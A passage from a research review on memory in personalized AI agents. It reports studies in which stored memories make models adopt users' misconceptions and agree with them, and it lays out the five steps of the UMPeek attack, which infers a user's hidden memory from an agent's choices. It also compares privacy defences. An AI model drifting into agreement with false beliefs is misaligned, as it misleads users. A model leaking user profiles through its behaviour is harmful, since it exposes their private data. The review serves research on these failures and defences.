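Memory can also carry a user's mistake from one conversation into another. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception, and then asked a question that the misconception would lead someone to get wrong. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any history switched to the user's wrong answer. GPT-5.2 switched in the following share of cases:

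| Questions | No history | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and medicine | 1.3% | 1.1% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Moral choices | 1.0% | 5.7% | 41.2% | 34.3% | 18.1% |

The main cause seems to be that the systems tend to store the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction. When the assistant in the conversation challenged the user instead of supporting them, Zep's rate for moral choices fell from 24.8% to 15.7%, but Mem0's hardly changed. When the user also admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

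A stored belief can mislead the model, but when the belief was right, it led the model to correct 72% to 87% of its wrong answers on moral choices. The model seems to treat whatever the memory contains as good evidence.

Evidence from real users supports this. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Jain and colleagues found that models often agreed with people more when given a memory profile of them.

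Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, report worse results from 18 models with stored memories in their prompts. The median model failed on 53% of questions designed to make it use an irrelevant memory, and on 97.8% of those designed to make it agree with the user. But a model failed a question if even one of three answers was bad, so the 53% rate means that between 18% and 53% of individual answers were bad. The team also used a search algorithm to find questions that made models fail, so failures should be less common in ordinary conversations.

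### Inferring what an agent knows from its choices

Hiding the memory from outsiders doesn't fully protect it. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, designed an attack called UMPeek for someone who legitimately deals with a user's agent, such as a service provider. The attacker sends ordinary requests and sees only the replies and visible actions. It can't ask the agent about its memory. The attack works in five steps:

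1. Send a request that leaves a choice open, such as a request for a restaurant that doesn't mention diet.
2. Look for a choice that the request didn't determine. If the agent recommends vegetarian places and excludes those that mainly serve meat, the user may be vegetarian.
3. Repeat the request to check that the choice wasn't a fluke.
4. Switch to another task, such as arranging catering, and see whether the same explanation fits.
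5. Keep only the claims that the agent's behaviour supports and never contradicts.

The team tested the UMPeek attack on four benchmarks, with three ways of storing what the agent knows about the user. UMPeek came first in every setting, and its overall score for recovering information was more than six times that of the best of seven other attacks. It also recovered stored information from three commercial memory services and a personal agent, OpenClaw. The sixfold lead is relative to other attacks and does not measure what share of a person's secrets UMPeek would reveal.

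An attacker could probably learn habits in the same way. If the invented worker's agent kept declining meetings on Friday afternoons, a client who proposed several meeting times could infer that the worker was usually busy then.

### Raw events, graphs and archetypes

No study appears to have compared how much the three kinds of memory expose about the same users. Li, Xiao and colleagues cite a related test on LongMemEval, in which replacing conversations with summaries of key facts cut the verbatim extraction of planted secrets by 64% to 76%. Their own attack shows that information can still leak through the agent's choices even when the original wording can't be extracted.

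The comparison below is reasoning from the designs, not a measured result:

| Memory | What a thief would find | What each prompt sends to the model's provider |
|---|---|---|
| Raw events | File names, times and exact actions | Five past events, or the whole log with a full-history prompt |
| Frequency graph | Applications, words from window titles, and rates | A sentence of percentages |
| Archetypes | Ready-made conclusions about the person | Five short descriptions |

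Raw events expose the most detail, but a thief has to work out what it means. Archetypes leave out most of the detail but contain the conclusion, so "Often looks up treatments for anxiety" could be more damaging than fifty browser entries. A wrong description could harm someone just as much as a true one. A frequency graph reveals the least in each prompt, although a single keyword, such as a client's name or an illness, can be sensitive.

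Storing less about a user doesn't necessarily make replies more discreet. LUNAR's intrusive answers came from prompts that included the full history, but OP-Bench found that memory systems which summarise the user put more unwanted personal detail in their replies than plain retrieval did.

### Deciding when to use a memory

The simplest safeguard is to retrieve a memory only if its embedding is close enough to the question's. When Pulipaka and colleagues raised the minimum cosine similarity from 0 to 0.6, misuse of irrelevant memories fell from 50% to 0%, and unwarranted agreement fell from 88% to 14%. But failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%, so a threshold of 0.6 was almost the same as switching memory off.

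A milder remedy was to have another model choose the memories. This cut misuse from 50% to 31% but raised failures to use a helpful memory from 19% to 27%. The filter barely reduced agreement with the user. It checks whether a memory is relevant, and a user's mistaken belief about a topic is relevant to questions about it.

Instructions can help too. Pulipaka and colleagues improved the prompt through automated trial and error. The resulting prompt, with instructions to sort memories by relevance and not to treat the user's opinions as facts, balanced safety and usefulness better than most of the alternatives. Hu, Long and colleagues tested five methods that check or condense memories after retrieval, and found a less favourable trade-off. The methods that reduced over-personalisation most, by up to 20.0%, often made the agent worse at ordinary memory questions, by up to 8.5%.

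A developer could also restrict each memory to one part of life, so that health records never affect travel advice. That would prevent some intrusive answers, but the agent couldn't consider the user's pollen allergy when planning a picnic. Many of LUNAR's questions required records from several parts of life.

Changing what the system stores has produced the best results so far. Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's extracted facts with summaries of about the same length that covered both sides of the conversation. GPT-5.2 then switched to the user's wrong moral choice 12.8% of the time, down from 41.0%, and its accuracy on LoCoMo rose from 73.6% to 75.7%. A warning that memories might contain misconceptions reduced the rate of switching only to 26.5%. The summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old, so they might work less well over months.

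Li, Xiao and colleagues tested three defences against UMPeek, the attack on hidden memories. Those that altered individual replies still let UMPeek recover a substantial amount of the memories. A stronger defence that tracked earlier requests reduced the leak but also made the agent less useful to its owner.

### Letting users inspect and delete entries

A user who can read the memory can correct a false archetype or remove a sensitive one. None of the tests of misuse above gave users that control, so its effect is largely unmeasured. The closest evidence is that most of Mem0's effect disappeared when the simulated users admitted their mistakes. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) describes a household robot that users can correct during everyday use. The robot records when a particular user needs help and with what, and the user's feedback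 updates that record without retraining the model.

Letting users inspect their stored memories would help less when an entry is true but the agent uses it badly. The cook in the HTTP example would see nothing wrong with a note about cooking, and a person with a misconception would probably approve the entry that records it. Users would need to see which memories influenced each answer, and to be able to tell the agent "don't use this at work" as well as "delete this".

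Everything the software derived from an entry also has to be deleted with it, including any archetype based on it. Deleting the record of the pollen allergy would protect the user's privacy, but the agent could no longer take the allergy into account when planning a picnic. Deletion also can't undo what an outsider has already inferred.
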